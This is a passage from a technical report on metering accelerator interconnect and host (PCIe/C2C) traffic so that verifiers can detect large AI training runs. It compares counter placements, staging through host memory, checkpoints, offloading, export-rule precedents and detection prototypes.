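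On TPU v4, four chips share a host with 50 Gb/s of network bandwidth, or about 1.6 GB per second per chip. The network is slower than PCIe, which carries 16 GB per second in each direction, according to JAX's *How to Think About TPUs*. The slowest case in the earlier calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model happens to assume the same 1.6 GB per second per accelerator, and training in that case took more than five times as long.

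Google makes such a slow connection workable by processing many tokens between exchanges. Google Cloud calculates the smallest batch for which the backward pass can hide the gradient exchange. At peak speed, the four chips perform 22,000 operations in the time that the host takes to send one bit. With two slices, each parameter requires 32 bits of traffic per step, and the backward pass performs four operations per parameter for every token. The smallest batch is therefore:

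22,000 × 32 ÷ 4 = 176,000 tokens per slice

With more than two slices, the traffic can double, which raises the minimum to 352,000. Google Cloud recommends about twice these numbers because the network sometimes drops packets.

The earlier break-even formula gives about 117,000 tokens for the two-slice case. In that formula, the traffic can overlap with the whole computation. Google Cloud counts only overlap with the backward pass, which is two-thirds of the computation, and this accounts for the entire difference between the two figures. Google Cloud also advises against tensor parallelism between slices because it needs too much bandwidth.

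### How much speed the TPUs lose

The closest comparison between direct and host traffic comes from *Pathways* (2022), which describes Google's software for running jobs across many TPUs. Google trained models with 64 and 136 billion parameters on two groups of TPUs connected only by the data-centre network. Training ran at about 97 per cent of the speed of a single group with the same total number of chips. Training the larger model required transferring 1,030 GB between the groups, or nearly 8 bytes per parameter, which is about what we would expect if each group sent the other a full set of 32-bit gradients. TPUs had no direct route to the network cards at the time, so the data presumably went through the hosts.

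Results from larger clusters are similar. Lohmeyer (2024), in *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU*, reports tests on a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, using pods of 256 chips. Scaling efficiency was 99 per cent with 12 pods and 94 per cent with 24, both relative to a baseline of four pods, which already have to communicate over the data-centre network. A single pod is a more relevant baseline because it needs only direct links and so sends no gradients through the host. Relative to one pod, efficiency with 24 pods was still over 90 per cent.

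Google had to improve its software to make this work at scale. In 2023 it ran a training job on 50,944 TPU v5e chips in 199 pods, with one copy of the model in each pod. Anantharaman (2023), in *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job*, reports that the links inside the pods had 58 times the total bandwidth of the network between pods. At first, copying data between the TPUs and their hosts slowed training, and the problem grew with the number of pods. Google changed the software so that this copying was no longer the bottleneck.

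Anantharaman also reports that the chips reached 66.86 per cent of their theoretical speed. That was on a single pod, where gradients don't have to pass through the host, so the figure doesn't show how much a detour through the host would slow training.

Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, also has a direct route. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain that its NICs can read and write TPU memory without using the host's CPU or memory, which they expect to lower latency and raise effective bandwidth. The chip has up to four times as much data-centre network bandwidth as the previous generation, so host staging that was fast enough for older networks could slow this one. A direct-path meter would count traffic that it would have missed on earlier TPUs, as long as it covers the chip's NICs.

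### Adjusting the estimate

Fire-Flyer 2 and FlexLink show how far real staging falls below a theoretical limit. The table's limit for HFReduce uses the theoretical peak memory speed instead of the practical speed, so that it can be compared with the earlier calculations. All speeds are in GB per second per GPU.

| Test | Theoretical limit | Achieved | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFReduce, eight GPUs per server | 17 (host memory) | 6.3 to 8.1 | 37 to 47% |
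| FlexLink all-reduce, two or four GPUs | 64 (PCIe) | About 30 | 47% |
| FlexLink all-gather, eight GPUs | 64 (PCIe) | About 23 | 36% |

The earlier limit of 29 GB per second per GPU for staging in an H100 server assumed the full theoretical memory speed. If that server also achieved 35 to 50 per cent of its limit, it would stage about 10 to 14 GB per second per GPU. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the whole transfer could still overlap with computation. Without any overlap, a step would take about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as on the direct route, instead of 1.1 times.

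The estimates for ordinary host NICs hardly change, because a 400 Gb/s NIC shared by eight GPUs is slower than even the reduced limit.

The TPU results need a different adjustment, because they come from an easier case. If the 175-billion-parameter model is spread evenly over the 256 chips in a pod, each chip has to send only about 2.7 GB of 16-bit gradients per step. Each GPU in the 70-billion-parameter example has to send 34.7 GB, because only eight GPUs share a copy of the model. An operator with small servers shouldn't expect to match Google's efficiency, but one with 72-GPU NVLink racks might, because that layout is much closer to Google's.

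None of these systems had an interconnect meter or an operator trying to avoid one. DeepSeek compared its host path with unusually slow direct transfers. FlexLink kept at least 78 per cent of the data on NVLink, so it never had to rely on the host. Google designed its chips, network and software around the host path over several years. An operator switching an existing GPU cluster to staging would start without that work. A closer test would train the same model twice on one modern GPU cluster, first with direct transfers and then with gradients staged through the host, and compare step times and the readings of the two kinds of meter.

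## Choosing where to count

A designer can put the counter at the accelerator's NVLink ports, at its host interface (PCIe or C2C), at the NIC, or on the network outside the server. The NIC may be a data-processing unit (DPU) such as NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which is a network card with its own general-purpose processors.

| Place | What it records | What it leaves out | Who controls it | Adding it to existing machines |
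|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink ports | Transfers between accelerators in one server or rack | Everything sent over PCIe or C2C, including direct transfers to a NIC | The chip's maker builds the counter, and the operator's software reads it | The chip already has counters |
| Host interface | Transfers to the CPU and drives, and usually to the NICs | NVLink traffic | Same as for NVLink | The chip already has PCIe counters |
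| NIC or DPU | Everything that passes through that card to the network, direct or staged | Transfers inside the server, and traffic through other cards and ports | The card's maker, and the operator who chooses the card | The operator can replace the card |
| Outside network | Everything on the metered cables | Everything inside the server or NVLink rack | The operator runs the switches, but a verifier could own a separate counter | Needs no change to the server |

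A verifier who metered every NIC or every cable would record all the gradients that servers exchange, including staged ones, but finding every card and cable would be difficult. NVIDIA's *Node Configurations* gives a GB300 tray four ConnectX-8 compute NICs and one BlueField-3, so a rack of 18 trays has 90 cards to meter, as well as its management ports. O'Gara and colleagues note that NICs and switches hold information only about the devices directly connected to them. The verifier would therefore have to combine many separate counts to work out which accelerators are exchanging data.

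The NIC is still the easiest part of the server to replace. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider it a promising place to add a meter to existing accelerators, because a third party might be able to build one without the accelerator maker's help. They note that Amazon already uses its own NICs in its 72-GPU NVIDIA racks. But large cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic, and replacing these would be expensive.

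A counter on the NIC's network port would miss any data that the ConnectX-8's built-in PCIe switch passes between devices in the same server. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025), an NVIDIA conference presentation, lists drives among those devices. NVIDIA also sells servers in which two GPUs share one ConnectX-8 and could exchange data this way.

### The first link out of the accelerator

On an H100 server, every route except NVLink begins on the GPU's own PCIe link, so a counter on that link records both direct and staged transfers. The operator can't avoid it by choosing a different route beyond the switch.

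Suppose a GPU sends 1 GB to a GPU in another server. The table shows what counters in the sending server would record, in GB. In the last column, the host NIC connects directly to the CPU.

| Counter | Direct transfer | Staged, then sent by the compute NIC | Staged, then sent by the host NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's PCIe port | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch's link to the CPU, both directions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
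| Compute NIC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Host NIC | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All counters added together | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only the GPU's PCIe port gives the same reading for all three routes, which is the main argument for counting at the accelerator. The designer needs two counters per GPU, one for NVLink and one for PCIe, and doesn't have to predict which NIC the operator will use.

The counter can't show where the data went after the switch, and its reading still depends on the training software. HFReduce, for example, sends about half as many bytes from each GPU as a ring does.

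### Counting each byte once

The last row of the table shows why a verifier shouldn't add PCIe and NIC counts. The sum is two to four times the amount of data sent, depending on the route. The receiving server's counters would record the same gigabyte again.

To avoid this, the designer can add up the bytes *sent* at the accelerators only:

total = bytes sent over NVLink + bytes sent over the host interfaces, for all accelerators

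The meter should report received bytes separately from sent bytes, because they include the same transfers plus data from the host. It should also report NIC counts in their own column, so the verifier can compare them with the accelerator counts. Blocks that NCCL relays through a neighbouring GPU are still counted twice.

Counts taken at different points won't match exactly, even when they cover the same transfer. According to a reply in *What does the metric "pcie throughput" mean specifically?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the company's PCIe metric includes headers as well as data. If each packet carried 256 bytes of data and 24 bytes of headers, the reading would be about 9 per cent higher than the amount of data transferred.

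### Applying the argument to other machines

Shen and colleagues list the A800, H800, H100, H200, H20 and GB200 as machines where traffic to the CPU and traffic to the NIC share a link. In the GB200, that link is C2C. Verda's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026), a cloud provider's technical post, confirms the layout that NVIDIA's software notes only suggested: network traffic has to cross the Grace CPU and then C2C to reach the GPU. The argument still holds, but the counter has to be on C2C, because a PCIe counter on the GPU could read close to zero while the GPU exchanged gradients with other racks.

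The GB300 normally sends direct transfers over PCIe and staged ones over C2C, so each interface needs a counter.

The PCIe count may include staged traffic as well as direct transfers. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ConnectX-8 Is A SuperNIC Designed For Blackwell Systems*, the switch in each ConnectX-8 connects to the GPU, the Grace CPU and a drive. That gives the GPU a second physical route to the CPU. If the software used it, the PCIe counter would record staged traffic and the C2C counter would record none, though the sum of the two would still be right.

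| Machine | Interfaces to count at each accelerator | What the host-interface counts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2, before NVLink bridges | PCIe | All traffic |
| A800, H800 and H100 servers | NVLink and PCIe | Direct and staged transfers together |
| GB200 | NVLink and C2C, and PCIe if connected | Direct and staged transfers together, on C2C |
| GB300 | NVLink, PCIe and C2C | Mostly direct on PCIe, mostly staged on C2C |
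| Vera Rubin | NVLink, PCIe and C2C | Possibly direct transfers on both |
| AMD servers | Infinity Fabric and PCIe | Direct and staged transfers together |
| TPUs before the TPU 8t | Google's direct links and PCIe | All traffic between slices |

The TPU 8t's NICs can read TPU memory directly, so a meter designer would have to find out whether the NICs use the same link as the host.

This scheme is harder to apply to the DGX Spark, because its CPU and GPU share one memory. The first link a staged gradient crosses is therefore the one to the NIC, so the NIC is a better place to count.

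### Counters that already exist

NVIDIA and AMD both provide byte counts for PCIe and for their direct links. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service runs a program on each enrolled server that collects the number of bytes each GPU sends and receives over PCIe and NVLink. The PCIe figures combine traffic to the host with traffic to other devices. The service's published metrics don't include C2C, so a verifier would need another tool for that count on a Grace-based machine.

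AMD's *XGMI, PCIe, and SDMA metrics sampling and monitoring* describes a tool that records similar counts: the data read and written over each Infinity Fabric link, and a running PCIe total that isn't split by direction. AMD describes the PCIe total as traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but direct transfers to a NIC can cross the same link. A designer should test whether the total includes them.

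NVIDIA and AMD both intend these counts for people who want their machines to run faster. NVIDIA says its PCIe counts are for capacity planning and troubleshooting, and its program runs on a server the operator controls. AMD's tool leaves the link counts off unless the user turns them on.

Ansari suggests using existing counters first for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are likely to cooperate, and sealed hardware where the verifier needs more assurance. With a cooperative operator, a designer could also use the existing counters to check the shared-link argument on a real server before anyone builds new hardware. Protecting the readings from a dishonest operator is a separate problem, which comes up again when the verifier checks that the count is complete.

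### Meters at the package boundary

FlexHEG would put the meter where the operator can't route around it. In what Petrie and Aarne call an interlock design, all data and instructions must pass through one component to enter the accelerator. FlexHEG's processor, sealed in the same tamper-proof enclosure as the accelerator, reads the data in the interlock's buffer. It can check the traffic against an agreed rule and issue a signed certificate, so the verifier doesn't have to see the data.

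The interlock could be part of the accelerator chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate device that relays its traffic. The closer it is to the processor, the more data it must handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its own memory, compared with 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe, counting both directions. An interlock for an interconnect meter needs to cover only NVLink and the host interface, because data going to the GPU's own memory doesn't leave the package.

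Petrie and Aarne's version for existing machines puts the interlock in the NIC. This is much easier to install, but data can still leave through the CPU and another card, so the interlock alone doesn't meter all of the chip's traffic. The design would work for traffic between servers if the enclosure held the whole server and every exit from it had an interlock. It would still leave out transfers inside the enclosure, which may be acceptable if the agreement covers only training across many servers.

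Another proposal is to plug a monitoring device into a spare PCIe slot. The device could read the accelerator's memory, but NVIDIA's current security mode for confidential workloads blocks such reads, and another component might give the device false data. It also couldn't directly count traffic between the GPU and other devices, because it wouldn't be on the path between them.

A design built into the accelerator would take longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

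### Capping or encrypting the host link

A manufacturer could make the host link less useful for training instead of counting the traffic on it. Adding delay to PCIe, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, would do little to stop gradients from being staged through host memory. In the earlier example of 128 copies of Llama 405B, the ring had 254 steps. An extra 100 microseconds per ring step would add about 25 milliseconds, or about 250 milliseconds if NCCL repeated the ring ten times. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so even the longer delay would add only 4 per cent. The delay would also slow ordinary work, because the CPU sends commands to the GPU over the same link.

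A bandwidth cap would be more effective, but on an H100 server it would have to go on the switch's link to the CPU, because a cap on the GPU's PCIe port would also slow direct transfers to the compute NIC. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a 100-fold slowdown required a limit of about 5.4 Gb/s per server. Loading the 140 GB model at that speed would take about three and a half minutes, which many operators could tolerate. Against an operator who exchanged 4-bit changes every 100 steps, the limit would have to be 14 Mb/s, and loading the model would take 22 hours.

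On a GB300, the manufacturer could cap C2C without affecting direct network traffic. But customers would lose C2C's fast access to CPU memory, and the cap would also have to cover the route to the CPU through the ConnectX-8.

If each accelerator encrypted everything it sends, only devices with the right key could read it. An operator could still send an encrypted gradient through host memory, but an accelerator without the key couldn't use it. The H100 already has hardware for encrypting PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink would need its own.

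The CPU is the weak point because it normally has to read the model's output, so it needs a key for at least some of the data. If its software could also decrypt gradients, it could pass them to any accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say that network switches that add up gradients would have to become part of the secured system. The same would apply to CPUs that add up gradients, as in HFReduce.

They estimate the cost of encryption as a share of an H100's computing power. They allow about 75 operations per byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. So:

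share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic encrypted | GB per second, both directions | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.48% |
| GPU's own memory | 3,000 | 11.4% |

Petrie and Aarne's stated 0.5 per cent for PCIe is right, but their printed calculation mistakenly uses 3,000 GB per second, the speed for memory, which would give 11 per cent. The PCIe speed they give elsewhere, 128 GB per second, gives 0.48 per cent. This percentage doesn't include added delay, which they say is a problem with the H100's current PCIe encryption. Counting should need much less work than encryption, because a counter only has to add up packet lengths.

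### A precedent in US export rules

The United States has already regulated AI chips by their total input and output bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips in October of that year. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm Arent Fox, gives the bandwidth threshold as 600 GB per second in both directions combined "over all inputs and outputs". This total included transfers to or from any chip other than volatile memory. A chip also had to meet a performance threshold to be controlled.

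PCIe therefore counted towards the total. The table adds it to NVLink for four NVIDIA chips, in GB per second for both directions.

| Chip | NVLink | PCIe | Total | At or above 600? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |

The wording's exception for memory chips also wouldn't apply to C2C, because the chip at the other end of the link is a CPU. An operator might still argue that C2C carries memory traffic, since it lets the GPU use the CPU's memory. A rule for an interconnect meter could use the same test to exclude the accelerator's own memory while still counting host memory. Arent Fox's summary also includes chips that are "programmable to have" the listed bandwidth, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid the threshold with a software setting that someone could later reverse.

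The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the bandwidth threshold in October 2023, citing public comments, recent technological developments and a review of the rule's effect on national security. It kept the performance threshold and added one for performance density. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quotes the bureau's explanation that some chips below the 2022 thresholds "were still useful for training advanced AI". The law firm Baker McKenzie says the changes were meant to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of smaller chips.

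Simplicity was a factor too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the calculations in the section that had contained the threshold, in response to complaints about complexity. But none of these explanations mentions a problem with counting every input and output. The threshold's main weakness was that a chip could have slower links and still be good for training, which is also a reason not to rely on a bandwidth cap.

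The precedent supports a broad definition of what to count, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure the traffic reliably. The 2022 rule applied to a chip's rated speed, which an exporter could calculate from its specifications, whereas a meter has to record what the chip actually sends on someone else's machine.

### The case against counting host traffic

One objection to counting traffic on the host interface is that it also carries training data, model weights and saved copies of the model, any of which a verifier could mistake for gradients. The amounts vary widely between jobs. A meter can reduce the problem by reporting each interface and direction separately, so that loading a model counts as received data and doesn't increase the sent total. This wouldn't distinguish gradients from saved copies of the model, since both leave the GPU. But leaving out the interface would hide the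 gradients too, and on most current machines it would also leave out ordinary direct transfers to the NIC.

Operators may also worry about confidentiality. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a precise record would show each GPU sending 34.7 GB about every 4.1 seconds. By the ring formula, the gradient on each GPU is about half that size. Multiplying by eight GPUs and dividing by two bytes per parameter gives the model's size, about 70 billion parameters. The same record shows how long each training step takes.

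An hourly total would reveal less, showing only that each GPU had sent about 30 TB, which could come from many combinations of model size and step time. However, it would give the verifier less evidence about what the traffic was. FlexHEG could examine the detailed record inside the enclosure and report only whether the operator had followed the rule. NVLink counts raise the same concern about disclosure, so leaving out PCIe wouldn't remove it.

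The cost depends on the design. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators could accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulation required it and 20 per cent with strong support from senior leaders. PCIe encryption uses half a per cent of computing power, which would fit within any of these limits, but the full cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a sealed processor is unknown. Collecting the existing PCIe counts should cost very little, because NVIDIA's and AMD's tools already report them alongside the counts for their direct links.

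## Telling training traffic from ordinary host traffic

A meter that covers the host interface also counts ordinary traffic such as training data, model weights and checkpoints (saved copies of a training run). Some jobs use host memory as extra space for data that doesn't fit on the accelerator. A verifier can compare volume, direction and timing to distinguish gradients from this other traffic.

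The table uses the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 128 servers. "In" means towards the accelerator.

| Traffic | Volume | Direction | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 0.1 GB per server per hour | In | A little at every step |
| Decoded video | Tens to hundreds of MB per sample | In | Every step, in uneven amounts |
| Model loading | 140 GB per copy | In | At the start, then rarely |
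| Checkpoints | 980 GB each, or 7.7 GB per server | Out | Every few minutes to every few hours |
| Optimiser state kept in host memory | 140 GB each way per step for the whole model | Both | Every step |
| Inference cache moved to the host | 0.33 MB per token | Both | Irregular, as users pause and return |
| Gradients through one 400 Gb/s host NIC | 180 TB per server per hour | Both | Every step |

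### Input data and model loading

Training text takes up little space. At 4 bytes per token, a server that processes 31,250 tokens every 4.1 seconds reads about 30 KB per second. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a Swiss 70-billion-parameter model, on text that took up about 63 TB. With 2,048 GPUs in four-GPU servers, each server's share would be about 123 GB for the whole run. A server in the example sends more than twice that much data in gradients at every step.

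Training runs for smaller models read data faster because they process more tokens per second. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus put more load on the storage system than training the 70-billion-parameter version, even though it used fewer servers.

Images need much more bandwidth. *Hiding Latencies in Network-Based Image Loading for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which a server loaded images over the network at about 6 GB per second, close to the limit of its connection. The server wasn't also training, so a real job would probably load them more slowly. Even at 6 GB per second, it would receive only 22 TB per hour, about an eighth of the gradient traffic in the table, and send almost nothing back.

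*DataHelix* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a compressed video clip of a few megabytes can expand to tens or hundreds of megabytes when the CPU decodes it. The system shares the decoding work between servers and sometimes moves decoded clips to even out the load. It can move them using NCCL, the library that normally carries gradients, so a direct-path meter may count input data as training communication.

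Loading the model is one-way traffic too, unlike an all-reduce.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the optimiser state, the extra data that training software keeps for each parameter to work out the next update. The optimiser state is much larger than the parameters. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, gives a checkpoint size of 105 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, of which 90 GB is optimiser state, and 912 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) assumes 14 bytes per parameter, which gives 980 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model.

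If the 128 servers share this equally and write a checkpoint every five minutes, each one sends:

980 GB ÷ 128 × 12 per hour ≈ 92 GB per hour

Gradients that fill a 400 Gb/s host NIC come to:

50 GB per second × 3,600 seconds = 180 TB per hour

The gradients are therefore about 2,000 times the volume of the checkpoints. Five minutes is also a short interval between checkpoints for a cluster of this size. MLCommons suggests about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, or one every 9.3 minutes with 16,000 accelerators. Its estimated failure rate is roughly proportional to the number of accelerators, so a cluster of 1,024 would need a checkpoint only about every 2.4 hours.

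The servers may not share the checkpointing equally. Lockwood points out that the software needs to save only one copy of the model. In the example, one copy fits in one server, so that server might send all 980 GB and the other 127 servers nothing. At five-minute intervals this is 11.8 TB per hour, still only a fifteenth of the gradient traffic.

Checkpoint traffic can look more like gradient traffic over a few seconds than over an hour. Dell Technologies' *Storage performance* reports a test of a 70-billion-parameter model on six servers, in which data reads peaked at 3.8 MB per second and checkpoint writes reached 7 GB per second. A verifier who saw only peak rates could mistake the checkpoint for a gradient exchange, but an hourly total would show how little data the burst contained.

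A checkpoint can also leave the accelerator long before it leaves the server. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, examined 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs. The patterns suggested that developers save often to drives inside the servers and copy only some checkpoints to shared storage. In one run of an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and typically took 3.6 minutes to arrive. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes keeping several recent checkpoints in host memory. A PCIe counter may therefore record many more checkpoints than a NIC counter.

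The comparison is much closer for low-communication training. With an exchange every 100 steps, each server in the example sends about 2.4 TB per hour, or 0.6 TB if it compresses the changes to 4 bits. Each participant in Covenant-72B sent about 6 GB per hour, less than the 92 GB of checkpoints, but also received up to about 108 GB per hour of other participants' changes. Saving checkpoints doesn't explain regular incoming traffic, so at these volumes the direction of traffic is better evidence of training than the total amount.

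### Host memory as extra space

Training with a common optimiser called Adam needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 GB for 70 billion parameters. Eight H100s have only 640 GB. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) introduced a way to train such models by keeping 2 of the 16 bytes on the GPU and the other 14 in host memory. In each step:

1. The GPU calculates the gradient and sends it to host memory, at 2 bytes per parameter.
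2. The CPU updates the parameters.
3. The GPU takes back the updated parameters, again at 2 bytes each.

For 70 billion parameters, this is 140 GB in each direction per step. If one eight-GPU server trained the model alone and completed a step every 4.1 seconds, its GPUs would send 123 TB per hour to the host and receive the same amount. On PCIe, this traffic looks much like gradients being sent to another server, even though none of it has to leave the machine.

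The next table shows why a verifier has to read the PCIe and NIC counts together. The first three rows are hourly totals for one server.

| Job | GPUs send | GPUs receive | NICs send | NICs receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with offloading, one server | 123 TB | 123 TB | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Gradients staged through a 400 Gb/s host NIC | 180 TB | 180 TB | 180 TB | 180 TB |
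| Checkpoints every five minutes | 92 GB | Almost nothing | 92 GB | Almost nothing |
| Loading the model once | Almost nothing | 140 GB | Almost nothing | 140 GB |

The PCIe and NIC counts won't always match when gradients leave the server. With DeepSeek's HFReduce, which adds up gradients on the CPU, the NIC sends only about a quarter of what the eight GPUs send. A large PCIe count with a smaller NIC count can therefore still come from training across servers. A large PCIe count with almost no network traffic points to offloading within one server.

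Training a large model from scratch this way would take far too long. At the speed assumed above, one server would need more than eight years to process the 2 trillion tokens that 128 servers process in 24 days. Offloading on one server is more useful for adapting an existing model.

Offloading also works across many servers, where it adds less host traffic to each. The GPUs first average their gradients, then each GPU sends only its share to the host. In the example, the 140 GB would be spread over 128 servers, or about 1.1 GB each way per server per step. Each server would still exchange 278 GB of gradients with the others.

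Newer systems move more data. *SuperOffload* (2025) is designed for NVIDIA's GH200, whose C2C link is much faster than PCIe. It sends 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because the GPU can convert between the formats faster than the CPU, which doubles the traffic to 280 GB each way for 70 billion parameters. On a single GH200, SuperOffload was up to 67 per cent faster than ordinary PyTorch training without offloading, partly because it freed GPU memory for larger batches. Honest operators with Grace-based machines may therefore choose offloading for speed, so a high C2C count alone isn't suspicious.

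*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the parameters in host memory as well. The GPU fetches each layer three times, for the forward pass, to recalculate intermediate results, and for the backward pass. It sends each gradient out once. With 16-bit numbers, a 70-billion-parameter model would move 420 GB into the GPU and 140 GB out per step, a three-to-one ratio quite unlike that of an all-reduce. MegaTrain trained models with up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 GPU with 1.5 TB of host memory.

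Offloaded data can also appear on the links between accelerators. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* that GPUs were idle for about a third of the time when training GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload. One version of their own system, for Huawei's CloudMatrix384, speeds up transfers from the host by sending some of the data over the accelerator interconnect. A direct-path meter on such a machine would count parameters from host memory as traffic between accelerators.

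Inference uses host memory too. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, the cache takes:

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 sets × 2 bytes ≈ 328 KB per token

The key-value cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 33 GB. The server can move it to host memory or a drive when the user pauses, and bring it back when the user returns. This traffic goes both ways, like gradient traffic, but its timing depends on the users and doesn't follow a regular training step.

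Published measurements of this traffic are scarce. StorageReview reports that one company's storage system handled 33,403 tokens per second in a cache test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If the system moved each token's cache entry once, it carried about 11 GB per second, or 39 TB per hour. A fully used 400 Gb/s NIC carries less than five times that much, though the storage system could serve many servers at once.

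### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working monitor that counts both PCIe and network traffic. They tested it on two rented servers with two A100 GPUs each. The GPUs had no NVLink, and the servers were connected by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link without GPUDirect RDMA.

The training traffic itself therefore used a host-side path in this experiment. A meter on the direct path would have missed all the gradients sent between the servers, but a counter on the ordinary network card recorded them.

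A small program on each server reported bytes and packets every 15 seconds. The table shows the traffic between servers, excluding the initial loading of the model.

| Job | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B or a small mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB per second on average |
| Generating text with Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 kB per second |
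| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps between bursts |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | Nothing most of the time, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |

In one place Sarbakysh and Moskvin give about 1 GB per second for training, but even that is 100,000 times the rate for text.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set two thresholds, 1 MB per second and 2 GB per hour. The hourly threshold is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB per hour averages 0.56 MB per second. Image generation stayed below the first threshold, but a busy service sending 700 kB per second continuously would reach 2 GB in about 48 minutes. Loading a model also exceeds the limits. They suggest allowing rare bursts, or loading models through a server that the verifier trusts.

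In the DiLoCo test, the two servers trained separately and exchanged weight changes every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the training because traffic during each exchange far exceeded 1 MB per second. The test used a basic version of DiLoCo without compression, and a threshold that catches its exchanges may miss ones compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's.

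Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe several other limits:

- They used only four GPUs, and models small enough to fit on one or two of them.
- They left out production features such as inference caches, as well as experimental AI work and other uses of the chips, such as weather simulation.
- The 15-second samples can miss short bursts, although the hourly total still includes them.
- The monitor covered only PCIe and the main network card, so it would have missed traffic on a management network.
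- It ran as ordinary software on the operator's own servers, so an operator could easily falsify the readings.

The test shows that simple counters can separate ordinary training from simple inference when both use the host path, but it doesn't establish that 1 MB per second is a workable threshold for a large inference service.

### Classifiers that use other chip readings

A verifier can also use evidence other than traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide once a second. Two are PCIe rates, one for each direction. The others cover power, temperature, clock speeds, memory and how busy the chip is.

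The data came from about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. With 30 seconds of readings, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate at detecting whether a GPU was training. Power is a useful signal because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Power readings could help detect training that offloads to host memory on one server, where a NIC counter records almost nothing.

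The false-positive rate was 3.06 per cent. If that rate applied evenly to 10,000 GPUs that were all running inference, about 300 would appear to be training in any 30-second period. A verifier would have to wait for repeated detections on the same machines before asking the operator to explain them.

When an operator disguised the training, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases but was above 90 per cent in most others. All these results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings.

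Rahman and Tajdari also report that the classifier learned to recognise NVLink traffic from multi-GPU training. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier must have relied on indirect signs such as changes in power. Adding an NVLink count might improve it. The 98.2 per cent is for all nine readings together, so a meter designer can't infer from it how well PCIe counts would work alone.

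### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this as a lot of inference with a little ordinary training. They warn that interconnect limits may not work against it, but they didn't test this. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs don't include a category for reinforcement learning either.

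Most of the servers in such a run could be producing answers, and only the servers that update the model exchange gradients. If the updating servers all fit in one NVLink rack, their gradients don't have to cross the network.

The servers that produce answers need new parameters after every update, or every few updates. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each server would receive 140 GB per transfer. With a new version every ten minutes, that is 840 GB per hour, while the server sends back little more than text. Each transfer looks like ordinary model loading, but an ordinary service has little reason to load a new model six times an hour, so a verifier could look for repeated loads of the same size.

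This sign is weaker when the operator trains only a small part of the model, as in the LoRA method, because the gradients and updates are then much smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list LoRA as another method that might defeat an interconnect limit.

### Inference split over several servers

Inference produces little network traffic only if each server, or each metered group of servers, holds a complete copy of the model. In the prototype, Llama 2 70B fitted on the two GPUs of one server, which helps explain the 10 kB per second.

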